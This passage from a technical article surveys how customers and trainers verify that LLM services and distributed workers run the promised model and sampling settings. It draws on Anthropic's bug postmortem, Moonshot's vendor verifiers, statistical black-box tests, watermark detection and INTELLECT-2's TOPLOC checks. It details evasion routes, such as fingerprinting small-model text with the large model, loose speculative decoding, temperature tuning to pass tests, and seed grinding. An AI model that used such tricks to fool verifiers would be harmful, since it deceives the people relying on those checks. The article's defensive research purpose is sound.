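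Rare faults are also hard to detect from benchmark scores, which vary by chance. If a fault affects 1% of answers and turns a tenth of those from right to wrong, the score falls by 0.1 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the score on a 500-question benchmark by about two percentage points. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

User reports could have revealed the three faults, but the faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so together they looked like random deterioration. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

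Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken implementations more reliably, and committed to running quality tests continuously on its live systems. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. These measures help Anthropic find its own errors, but none of them lets a customer check an answer.

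### Which checks would have found the faults

Detecting the lost token required checking the sampler. According to Anthropic, the error occurred after the model had computed its scores, so checks based on a commitment to the weights, an activation fingerprint or a proof of the forward pass could all have passed while Haiku 3.5 was returning wrong tokens.

A verifier who had the correct logits and knew the sampling settings could still have detected some of the errors. The December 2024 fault was detectable this way because it occurred at temperature zero. With top-p at 0.99, if the top token has 99.5% of the probability, it is the only token allowed, and returning any other violates the declared setting. But if the top token has 60%, only same-seed replay can show that the sampler should have returned it.

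The replay also has to use a sampler that works. Running Anthropic's code on the same kind of chip, with the same batch size, might have reproduced the error and confirmed the wrong token. An independent implementation would have avoided that. Karvonen and colleagues tested one against simulated bugs, and the section on Token-DiFR gives their results.

It is harder to tell which step corrupted the output, because Anthropic does not identify the operation that produced the wrong probabilities. If the error was in the forward pass, a fingerprint recorded during generation could have revealed it. A proof computed later on a healthy machine would have passed, but its logits would have given the Thai greeting an extremely low probability. A verifier who looked up each delivered token in those logits could therefore have found the fault without a seed.

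Whether verification would have caught the misrouted requests depends on what the long-context servers did differently, which the report leaves out. If they computed different logits from the standard servers, a comparison against the standard configuration would have found the fault, but a check that the weights were genuine might not have.

The report contains no sign of deceit. Anthropic sent the compiler's engineers a test case that reproduced the top-k error, and it states that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. But its customers had to take that statement on trust, because the output looks the same whether a compiler error or an employee removed a token.

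### The hosts of Kimi K2

Only Anthropic could compare its faulty servers with healthy ones. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can compare the companies' versions. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI made such a comparison for its model Kimi K2 after users complained about other companies' versions.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests tool calls, the structured requests through which a model asks other software to do something, such as run a search. It sends each host 4,000 requests and measures two things. The first is whether the host's model makes a tool call on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. If $P$ is the share of the host's calls that the official service also made, and $R$ the share of the official calls that the host also made, the similarity score is

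$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The second is the share of calls that follow the required format.

Repeated runs on Moonshot's official service do not match perfectly, because the model samples at random. They scored 76% on average for K2 Thinking, a version that reasons before answering, and 84% for K2 0905. Moonshot therefore accepts scores above 73% for K2 Thinking and above 80% for K2 0905. The table gives Moonshot's results of 15 November 2025, including those for two open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, which it tested alongside the commercial hosts.

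| Host or program | K2 Thinking: similarity | K2 Thinking: valid calls | K2 0905: similarity | K2 0905: valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | accepted | 100% | accepted | 100% |
| Infinigence | accepted | 99.9% | accepted | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | accepted | 99.0% | accepted | 99.8% |
| NovitaAI | 72.2% | 96.5% | accepted | 100% |
| GMICloud | accepted | 96.0% | – | – |
| AtlasCloud | accepted | 95.7% | accepted | 72.4% |
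| SGLang | accepted | 95.5% | accepted | 73.1% |
| vLLM | accepted | 87.2% | accepted | 76.0% |
| Parasail | accepted | 87.1% | – | – |
| DeepInfra | accepted | 86.9% | accepted | 100% |
| Google Vertex | accepted | 85.8% | – | – |
| Together | accepted | 84.6% | accepted | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 68.1% | 83.0% | accepted | 96.7% |
| Volc | – | – | accepted | 72.9% |
| Baseten | – | – | accepted | 72.5% |
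| Groq | – | – | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | – | – | 50.6% | 84.5% |

The worst similarity scores reflect large differences in behaviour, but a low score does not identify its cause. Nebius made 644 tool calls where Moonshot's service made 1,274, and Chutes made 3,657 against 1,958. DeepInfra had a perfect format score on one model and 87% on the other, which suggests a problem with one installation more than a general habit of cutting corners. Moonshot advises hosts to update their software, correct the labels of earlier tool calls in the prompt, and force the format with an allowed-token mask. A host that runs the right weights and samples honestly can therefore still produce more invalid calls because it applies no mask. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* traces poor results on that program mostly to the chat template, which lays out the conversation as text for the model. Proving the forward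 pass on the supplied text or replaying the draw would not have found this error, because it was in the prompt.

Moonshot AI has since replaced this test with the Kimi Vendor Verifier, introduced in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* alongside the model Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. The company had investigated odd benchmark scores reported since the release of K2 Thinking and found that wrong decoding settings explained a significant portion of them. Such mistakes are easy to make because Moonshot lists a default temperature of 0.6 for the standard K2 models and 1.0 for the thinking ones. A host that ran a thinking model at 0.6 would raise the probability of token A in the three-token example from 66.5% to 82%, even with the correct weights.

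The new verifier first checks that a host enforces the settings, and it runs the benchmarks only if the host passes. The benchmarks cover reading text in images, other visual questions, competition mathematics, tool calls and programming. The full evaluation took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. At release, Moonshot published scores only for its own service and promised a public leaderboard of hosts. The November 2025 table does not show which hosts enforce temperature and top-p, because it includes no test of this.

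The settings check is much weaker than its name suggests. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, which documents an open-source version, describes a series of short requests that ask the model to say "OK". Some contain a forbidden value for temperature, top-p, one of two repetition penalties or the number of answers, and the host should refuse them with an error code. Others contain the default value, and the host should accept them. The check records only whether the host accepted or refused each request. A host that refused every forbidden temperature but then sampled at 0.3 would get full marks, and only the benchmarks that follow might reveal the wrong temperature.

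Moonshot changed the temperature rule for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that hosts the model, at first failed 30 of the verifier's tests, 26 of them because it had not built a feature for adding tools during a conversation. It also refused every temperature except 1. Moonshot explained that hosts should accept any value from 0 to 1, because the model always samples at 1 whatever the customer sends. DigitalOcean changed its check and later passed the full suite. A customer who asks a compliant K3 host for temperature 0 therefore gets a normal reply sampled at temperature 1, and cannot check it as greedy output.

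## What a customer can test from outside

Kimi K3 is not the only model that ignores a customer's temperature setting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how far 205 models can count identical items. Each question has one right answer, so they requested temperature zero throughout. They found that 33 of the models offer no temperature control:

| Provider | Models | What the service does with a temperature setting |
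|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27 (the o-series and the GPT-5 family) | Rejects it |
| Anthropic | 5 (from Opus 4.7 onward) | Rejects it, or accepts and ignores it |
| Google | 1 | Accepts and ignores it |

A further 25 models do not accept a seed. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash accept a temperature but ignore it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 are among the models that reject one, so the customer at least knows that the setting had no effect.

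Even where temperature zero works, repeating a prompt is a weak test. Dai and Fan asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, which applies the temperature-zero setting, the same counting questions in five separate runs. At 83% of the sequence lengths, the five runs were either all right or all wrong. Independent random draws with the same accuracy would have agreed about as often (87%).

Dai and Fan examined a reseller that offered models under Claude, GPT and Grok names. The eight Claude names they scanned gave identical answers to at least 197 of 210 questions, mistakes included, and the operator confirmed that one Opus-class model served all eight. They also concluded that the reseller did not apply the temperature setting, because one question asked eight times at temperature zero got two different answers. The evidence for this is much weaker, since rounding can produce the same result on a server that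 does apply the setting.

Customers usually see little besides the text. At best, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, note, they typically get limited extras such as the log-probabilities of the top five tokens. Most outside tests therefore collect many replies and compare them statistically with replies from a trusted copy of the model. (The section on Token-DiFR covers spot checks at temperature zero.)

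### Comparing two sets of replies

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test of whether two sets of replies could come from the same distribution. The customer collects one set from the service and the other from the trusted copy, using the same prompts and settings. The test then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of replies within each set to their similarity across the sets. If $P$ is the distribution of trusted replies and $Q$ that of the service's replies, then

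$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}\,[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}\,[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}\,[k(y,y')].$$

The function $k$ scores the similarity of two replies to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple score, the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which both replies have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

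Suppose each reply is a single token from the earlier three-token example, and the service samples at temperature 0.5 instead of the promised 1. Two trusted replies match 51% of the time, two service replies match 77% of the time, and a trusted reply matches a service reply 61% of the time. The discrepancy is 0.51 + 0.77 − 2 × 0.61, or about 0.06. It would be zero if the service used the promised temperature.

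The discrepancy between real samples is never exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a discrepancy chance alone produces. One way is to pool all the replies, split them at random into two new sets, recompute the discrepancy, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these splits with a discrepancy at least as large as the original. A tester who can query the trusted copy freely can instead draw both sets from it repeatedly, as Gao and colleagues did 1,000 times.

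In their main experiments, the models continued 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages, at temperature 1 and for up to 50 tokens. Each side supplied 250 replies, an average of ten per prompt. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught the change in about three of four attempts. The table compares those changes with a wrong temperature:

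| Model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1.5 | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 93% | 79% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral | 100% | 97% | 89% | 30% | 72% |

Large temperature errors are therefore easier to catch than most changes to the weights. Gao and colleagues did not report results for smaller errors, such as a temperature of 0.9 instead of 1. Unlike the watermark discussed below, the one in the table alters the probabilities, because it adds a fixed bias to a changing set of tokens.

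The Hamming kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss changes in which words occur together. Suppose a correct service returns "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. A faulty service that also returned "New Angeles" and "Los York", with all four replies equally likely, would have a discrepancy of zero, because each word would still appear equally often in its position. Kernels that compare whole strings can detect this fault, but they need far more replies.

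Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 of them. They accepted a match with either 32-bit or 16-bit weights and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider received the results before publication.

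All of Perplexity's endpoints failed the test. In the paper's example, three Perplexity replies to one prompt all named the same publisher and year, while the three reference replies varied. A low temperature would produce this kind of repetition, but it is unlikely to explain why Perplexity's Llama 3.1 8B solved only 6% of a set of programming tasks, compared with 67% for the reference model. The test shows that the distributions differ but does not identify the cause.

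*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, usually at close to its false-alarm rate. It also reported large discrepancies between instances of the same model, even at a reputable host. It attributed these to differences in serving software, which means an honest provider can fail the test.

### Ranking each reply

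Zhu and colleagues' rank-based uniformity test needs only one reply per prompt from the service. It works as follows:

1. The tester sends the service $n$ ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. For each prompt, the tester generates $m$ replies with a local copy of the model, using the same settings.
3. The local copy scores every reply. It ranks the whole vocabulary by probability at each position, with the likeliest token first, and averages the logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the reply.
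4. For prompt $i$, the tester counts the local replies that score lower than the service's reply ($b_i$) and those that tie with it ($t_i$). A random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 breaks the ties:

$$r_i = \frac{b_i + u_i\,t_i}{m}.$$

If the service runs the same model with the same settings, its reply is one more draw from the local distribution, so $r_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, a reply that scores above 62 of 100 local replies and ties with four gets an $r_i$ between 0.62 and 0.66.

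The Cramér–von Mises test checks whether the $n$ values are spread evenly. It sorts them from the smallest, $q_1$, to the largest, $q_n$, and adds up their squared distances from evenly spaced points:

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(q_j - \frac{j-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

In the three-token example, token A has the lowest score. It makes up 66.5% of the local replies at temperature 1, so replies of A get values spread between 0 and 0.665. A service that secretly samples at temperature 0.5 returns A 86.7% of the time, so too many of its values fall in that range.

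The two tests make different demands on the customer. The figures are for the standard experiments in each paper:

| | Model equality testing | Rank-based uniformity test |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the service | 250 (25 prompts, about 10 each) | 100 (100 prompts, 1 each) |
| Replies from the reference | 250, plus more if the tester simulates the null distribution | 10,000 (100 per prompt) |
| Access to the reference | Text only | Text and logits |
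| Maximum reply length | 50 tokens | 30 tokens |

Sending each prompt once also makes the test harder for a provider to recognise. Because a provider might use a substitute model for only some requests, Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate over shares of substituted requests from 0 to 100%. With 100 paid replies per test, the average for three models with 4-bit weights was 39% to 64% with the rank test and 21% to 63% with MMD. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights. When the provider secretly added a jailbreaking instruction to the prompt, the rank test's average detection rate was 86% to 90%.

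They also varied temperature from a baseline of 0.5 and top-p from a baseline of 1, using two models and two sets of prompts. The rank test again had more power than MMD and was less sensitive to a harmless formatting difference. One host omitted the space at the start of each Mistral reply. MMD, which compared the text character by character, flagged the host in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19%. With the space restored, MMD's rate fell to 21%.

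Small temperature errors take many more prompts to detect than large ones. Zhu and colleagues assumed that the probability of the $k$-th most likely token is proportional to $k^{-s}$. They showed that the number of prompts needed to detect a small shift $\varepsilon$ in $s$ grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$. Changing the temperature to $T$ replaces $s$ with $s/T$, so under this assumption, detecting a temperature error half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

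Both tests need a trusted reference, which customers of closed models don't have. They can use MMD to compare a service with its own past replies, but this reveals only that something changed. The tests also cover only the prompts the tester chose, so a provider that steers answers about one product will pass a test on Wikipedia excerpts. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider that knows the method. Such a provider might tune the temperature of a cheaper model until its replies pass. Above all, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, these tests compare distributions without conditioning on a shared seed, so they cannot show that any particular token was correct.

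### Estimating the settings

A customer may want to know the actual temperature, not just whether it is wrong. If tokens A and B have logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, and no filter, bias or penalty interferes, their probabilities reveal the temperature:

$$T = \frac{z_A - z_B}{\log(p_A/p_B)}.$$

If token A's logit is 1 higher than token B's, A appears 2.7 times as often as B at temperature 1 and 7.4 times as often at temperature 0.5. A customer needs about 60 replies of A or B to tell these two temperatures apart with an 80% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. Telling temperature 1 from 0.9 takes about 3,400 replies. Longer replies help because each one contains many random draws.

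Most research on this dates from 2023. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (2023) describes how to recover the decoding method and its settings in stages. In three tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the estimated temperature was within 0.01 of the true value, such as 0.857 for a true setting of 0.85.

To identify top-k, the method counts how many different tokens appear as the next token. If the count is the same after different texts, it is probably k. With top-p, the count changes with how the model spreads probability across tokens. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023) reduced the number of replies needed by using prompts that give many tokens nearly equal probabilities. If 50 tokens remain after filtering and all are equally likely, a customer needs about 225 replies on average to see every one.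 With unequal probabilities, seeing the rarest tokens could take thousands.

These estimates work best when the customer knows the exact text before each draw. Many current models write hidden reasoning before the visible answer, so the customer does not know all of that text, and the old query counts probably do not apply.

### A sampler that uses a secret key

Suppose a service passes every test so far. Its random numbers could still come from a secret key. Google's SynthID-Text does this for a benign purpose, as a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets the key's owner recognise the text later. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe its procedure, called tournament sampling:

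1. A hash function combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a seed.
2. The seed defines $m$ functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1.
3. The sampler draws $2^m$ candidates from the model's probabilities, after temperature, top-k and top-p have acted. The same token can appear more than once.
4. The candidates meet in random pairs. The one with the higher value under the first function wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The winners meet again under the second function, and so on.
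5. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates per token, so it is more practical to calculate how each round changes the probabilities. Let $G$ be the total probability of all tokens with the value 1. After one round, a token with probability $p$ and value $g$ has probability

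$$p' = p\,(1 + g - G).$$

The table applies one round to the three-token example, with two opposite sets of values:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| After a round with values 0, 1, 0 | 50.2% | 43.0% | 6.8% |
| After a round with values 1, 0, 1 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
| Average of the two rounds | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

Each round strongly favours some tokens, but opposite sets of values are equally likely, so the effects cancel on average. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem that, with two candidates per match and any number of rounds, the token distribution averaged over random seeds equals the model's own. Dathathri and colleagues call this non-distortionary sampling. Matches with more than two candidates make the watermark stronger but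 distort the probabilities.

The cancellation fails if the same four tokens recur in a reply, because they produce the same seed and favour the same next tokens. SynthID-Text therefore samples normally whenever a four-token context repeats. With this rule, the probability of a whole reply, averaged over keys, also equals the model's own probability for that reply.

The owner of the key can still recognise the text without running the model. The detector recomputes the values of the delivered tokens and averages them. Watermarked text scores higher than the 0.5 average of ordinary text. In the two rounds in the table, the expected value of the chosen token averages 0.68. The signal is weak when the model is nearly certain of every token, because the candidates are then almost all the same.

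Google tested the watermark on live traffic by sending some Gemini requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across about 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate speed test on the smaller model Gemma 7B, the watermark added 0.57% to the time per token. Google then deployed it in the Gemini and Gemini Advanced chatbots. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that Gemini still used the watermark in May 2025 and that outsiders who check a text get only a yes or no, without a score.

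User ratings show that the watermark doesn't harm quality, but they can't show who chose the random numbers. The rank test can't either, because it takes one reply to each of 100 different prompts. Four-token contexts seldom recur across such replies, so the effects of the key largely cancel out, as in the last row of the table. MMD may work better because several replies to the same prompt are likely to share some contexts, but Gao and colleagues tested it only on the watermark that distorts probabilities.

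### Detecting a keyed sampler

To detect a key, the customer has to make the sampler reuse it under controlled conditions. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, designed tests for three families of watermark. The costs are their estimates at GPT-4o prices:

| How the sampler uses the key | What the test looks for | Replies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
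| It adds a bias to tokens selected by the key and the preceding words | A preference that depends on the last few words but not on earlier text | About 9,000 | Under $3 |
| It draws from a fixed list of random numbers, starting at a random place | Too few different replies | 1,000 | Under $0.30 |
| It uses the key only for contexts it has not seen recently | A different preference when the context is new | 150 | Under $0.10 |

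In the first test, the model completes a sentence with one of four fruits. The sentence ends in a repeated digit, and the tester varies both the digit and the words before it. An ordinary model may prefer one fruit, but the digit should hardly affect its choice. If a particular digit raises or lowers a fruit's probability regardless of the earlier words, a key is the likely cause.

The second test counts repeated replies. If the list has $K$ starting places, the sampler can give at most $K$ different replies to a prompt. The expected number among $n$ replies is

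$$K\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right).$$

If a sampler picks at random from 256 starting places, 1,000 replies should include about 251 different ones. With 2,048 starting places, they should include about 791. An ordinary sampler should give 1,000 different replies if the prompt is open-ended and the replies are long enough.

In the third test, the tester asks the model to repeat a random string and then choose between two fruits. The tester does this 75 times while the sampler still has the string in memory and 75 times after that memory has cleared. If the key affects only new contexts, the proportions of the two fruits will differ between the two sets of answers.

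Gloaguen and colleagues ran the tests on seven open models. A test's median p-value fell below 0.05 only when the model used a watermark from the family that the test targets. They found no evidence of these watermarks in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. After Google published SynthID-Text, they detected it on Gemma 7B but found no evidence of it in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API. The API result does not contradict Google, which had announced the watermark for its chatbots.

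*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) describes a related method, Water-Probe. It samples repeatedly under the same key and checks whether switching keys changes the replies consistently across different prompts. The paper reports high accuracy in detecting several types of watermark.

A probe can fail if its design overlooks details of the implementation. SynthID-Text's rule for repeated contexts lets customers switch the watermark off at a chosen position and compare the results. But according to *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), the standard open-source version starts each reply with an empty record of past contexts and does not add the prompt to it. Putting the repeated passage in the prompt therefore doesn't switch the watermark off, and the model has to write the passage twice in its reply.

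All of these methods depend on customers being able to make the sampler reuse its key. A provider can prevent this by hashing the key with a new counter value for every request, so that no seed repeats. If the hash function is secure, the seeds look random to anyone without the key, however many replies they collect. The provider can still compute every seed in advance and skip the ones whose output it dislikes.

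## The checks on untrusted workers in the INTELLECT-2 training run

In 2025 Prime Intellect trained a language model on text generated on strangers' computers. It could check this text far more closely than the customers in the previous section could, because it had the model's weights, supplied the software that the computers were supposed to run, and could require evidence with each text. But its checks did not repeat the random draws, so it had to judge the sampling by the probabilities of the generated tokens.

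### Why workers had reason to cut costs

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model starting from the open model QwQ-32B. In each round, a recent version of the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 problems in mathematics or programming. Software graded the answers, and training made the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above average for their problem.

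Writing the answers took about 4.5 times as much computation as the training. Prime Intellect left the writing to outside contributors (the workers), and anyone could join. A machine with four RTX 3090 consumer graphics cards was enough, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-2*. Workers uploaded their answers in files, and Prime Intellect's own machines (the validators) checked each file. Accepted files went into training. A worker whose file failed paid a penalty and was removed from the run.

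Workers earned rewards for valid files, so they gained by spending less to produce them. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up 64 gigabytes and need at least three 24-gigabyte graphics cards. At four bits per parameter, they would fit on one. A smaller model would need even fewer resources, and with any model a short answer takes less computation than a long one. These shortcuts would all have harmed the training, because the trainer treated every text as if a recent version of the model had written it.

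### The TOPLOC fingerprint

To check that workers used the right weights, Prime Intellect relied on an activation fingerprint that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, had introduced a few months earlier. It works as follows:

1. While the model writes, the worker's software keeps the output of the final layer, the list of numbers from which the model computes the logits.
2. After every 32 tokens, the software picks out the 128 largest of these numbers and their positions. It stores them compactly by fitting a polynomial through them.
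3. The validator recomputes the numbers by prefill and compares the largest ones with the worker's record, allowing for small rounding differences.

Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, or about eight bytes per token. Storing the full output of the final layer for 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes for a model like Llama 3.1 8B. Making the fingerprints slowed the workers by only about 1%, because the main processor built them while the graphics cards kept generating text.

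Jaghouar and colleagues state that TOPLOC reliably detects quantized weights on varied hardware, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it misses small changes such as quantization. TOPLOC uses one tolerance for all models. A worker who quantizes the model to fit it on a single GPU may therefore be harder to catch than one who submits fingerprints from a different model.

Checking usually took less than a minute, partly because the validators examined only a random sample of the submitted data. Spot checks can deter cheating if the penalty is high enough. Suppose validators check a share $q$ of the files and a check recognises a certain kind of cheating with probability $d$. A worker who cheats on $n$ files then escapes with probability

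$$(1-qd)^n.$$

If validators check one file in ten and always recognise the cheating, a worker who cheats on 50 files escapes 0.5% of the time. If the checks can't recognise the cheating, $d$ is zero and the worker always escapes, even if validators check every file.

### A valid fingerprint for another model's text

TOPLOC alone has $d = 0$ for one very profitable kind of cheating. A worker writes the answer with a small model, runs the finished text once through the large model by prefill, and records the fingerprint during that pass. The validator later runs the same computation on the same text with the same weights, so the fingerprints match. Ong and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and *VeriLLM* (2025), which proposes a different verification system, describes the same trick.

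The worker still has to run the large model, but only for prefill, which takes less compute than generation. Suppose the small model takes 5% as much compute to run as the large one. If prefill is three to five times faster than generation, as Karvonen and colleagues estimate, the disguised text takes between 25% and 38% as much compute as one generated honestly. In a later run, Prime Intellect measured that checking a text took one twenty-fifth as much compute as generating it. At that ratio, the disguised text would take about 9% as much.

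*VeriLLM* counters the trick by having verifiers work out the next token from the recomputed final-layer values and compare it with the token in the text. This works for greedy decoding, but with random sampling, text from honest workers will also contain many tokens that differ from the verifier's.

### Looking for a second cluster of probabilities

Prime Intellect used a statistical check in which the validator looks up the probability that the large model gave each token in a text. Jaghouar and colleagues expect most of these probabilities to be near 1 and few to be near 0 if the worker is honest, because an honest worker samples unlikely tokens only as often as their probabilities allow. For example, if the tokens with probabilities below 1% have a combined probability of 2% at a typical position, such tokens should make up about 2% of the text.

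A small model sometimes picks a token that the large model considers very unlikely, so the probabilities that the large model assigns to the small model's text should show a second cluster near 0. If this happens at 8% of positions, a 2,000-token answer contains 160 such tokens, compared with about 40 in an answer generated by the large model. Mathematics and code suit the check well because most of their tokens are easy to predict.

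The check works less well where many continuations are equally good. When a model names a character in a story, each candidate name may have a probability below 1%, so any honest choice has a probability near 0. The rank test in the previous section avoids this problem by comparing a reply with honest replies to the same prompt. The INTELLECT-2 report gives neither the threshold at which validators rejected a text nor the check's error rate, so it is unclear how much variation they tolerated.

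A cheating worker can also avoid the second cluster. In speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation, a small model drafts several tokens at a time and the large model checks them in one pass. The standard acceptance rule preserves the large model's probabilities exactly, but a worker could use a looser rule that accepts any drafted token to which the large model assigns a probability of at least 5%. Almost no tokens in the text would then have probabilities near 0, even though the small model chose most of the text.

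Mild temperature changes pass for a similar reason. For the three-token example from the first section, the table shows how often a sampler picks each token at three temperatures, and the average probability that a validator would compute at temperature 1 for the chosen token.

| Actual temperature | Token A (66.5%) | Token B (24.5%) | Token C (9.0%) | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% | 56% |
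| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 1.1 | 63.9% | 25.7% | 10.4% | 50% |

A lower temperature moves the probabilities of the chosen tokens towards 1, away from the region the validator checks. A slightly higher temperature moves them towards 0 but creates no separate cluster. Karvonen and colleagues found that averaging over many tokens can reveal the change. However, when they adjusted the temperature of a quantized model until its average matched that of the original, the test did little better than guessing, so a worker can exploit an average too.

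### Checking how a text ends

In the main run, the prompts asked the model to think for between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, so a worker could save a lot of computation by stopping early. The termination check accepts a text only if it reaches the maximum length or ends with an end token to which the large model gave a probability above 0.1. A worker who stops mid-calculation and adds an end token will almost always fail this check.

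The check also rejects some honest texts. Suppose the end token has a probability of one in 100,000 at each of 6,000 positions in the middle of an answer. An honest sampler with no filter will stop at one of these positions in about 6% of texts, and the check rejects all of those texts. A top-p filter would prevent most of these early stops, but it could still allow an honest ending with a probability of 8%, which the check would reject. Rounding adds a few more failures, since a probability of 10.1% on the worker's machine may be 9.9% on the validator's.

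The threshold also checks only that the end token was plausible, not that the sampler drew it. If that token has a probability of 15% after some paragraph, an honest sampler continues 85% of the time, but a cheating worker can stop there every time and still pass.

Reasoning models write out their thinking, then a marker that closes it, then the answer. A worker could also stop early by inserting the marker too soon and letting the model finish normally. The final end token would be likely, and one improbable marker among thousands of tokens would not form a cluster.

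### The seed that assigned the problems

Workers could also have saved effort by choosing easy problems or reusing ones they had already solved. To prevent this, the software picked each worker's problems with a pseudorandom generator and a prescribed seed:

$$\text{seed} = \text{node address} \times \text{step} + \text{submissions so far in this step}.$$

The node address identifies the worker's machine, and the step is the current round of training. A machine with address 1,000 would use seed 12,000 for its first submission in step 12 and seed 12,001 for its second. Validators computed the same seed, repeated the selection and checked that the file contained answers to the right problems. A worker could not skip a set of problems by withholding the file, because the submission count would not increase until the worker submitted something.

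This seed determined which problems a worker had to answer. It did not affect the random numbers used to pick the tokens, so a validator could not use it to reproduce any of the draws.

The assignment rule can also be exploited, because everything in its formula is public or predictable, including the worker's own address. Someone who can create addresses freely could calculate which problems each one will get and register only the convenient ones. The formula does not prevent this, though the cost of registering extra machines would limit it.

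### Choosing among genuine texts

Even with fixed problems, a worker can generate several answers and submit the one it prefers. This is called seed grinding, and here it can save the worker money. Suppose half of the model's answers to a problem take 2,000 tokens and the other half take 10,000. An honest worker generates 6,000 tokens per answer on average. A worker that abandons every attempt that passes 2,000 tokens and starts again needs two attempts on average, or 4,000 tokens. The trainer then receives only short answers, although each one comes from the right model and has a valid fingerprint, ordinary token probabilities and a natural ending.

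Selection by correctness would distort the training more directly. The training method, GRPO, scores each answer by how far its reward $r$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of its group, measured in standard deviations $\sigma$:

$$A = \frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

If 4 of the 16 answers to a problem are right, each right answer scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the worker replaces wrong answers until 8 are right, the scores become 1 and −1. The model then learns less from each right answer, although all 16 texts are genuine. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) reports a similar weakness in an experiment where the defences stopped every kind of tampered text except unusually long answers selected from the model's own output.

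A worker may not even have needed to select answers, because workers graded their own. The INTELLECT-2 report lists only one check on the reported grades, that they lie within fixed bounds, and a wrong answer with a grade of 1 would pass it.

### Rejection rates and later runs

Jaghouar and colleagues do not report how many files the validators rejected, or how many of those were honest. Prime Intellect did publish a false-positive rate for its next large run, which produced SYNTHETIC-2, a dataset of four million texts. According to the company's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), TOPLOC's rate was 0.000925%, or 37 penalties.

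That rate is 37 penalties divided by four million texts, so it counts every penalty as a mistake. The risk to contributors was larger than it sounds, since there was one penalty for every 34 of the run's 1,253 graphics processors. The rate also doesn't measure missed cheating. To measure that, Prime Intellect would have had to submit dishonest texts on purpose and count how many passed.

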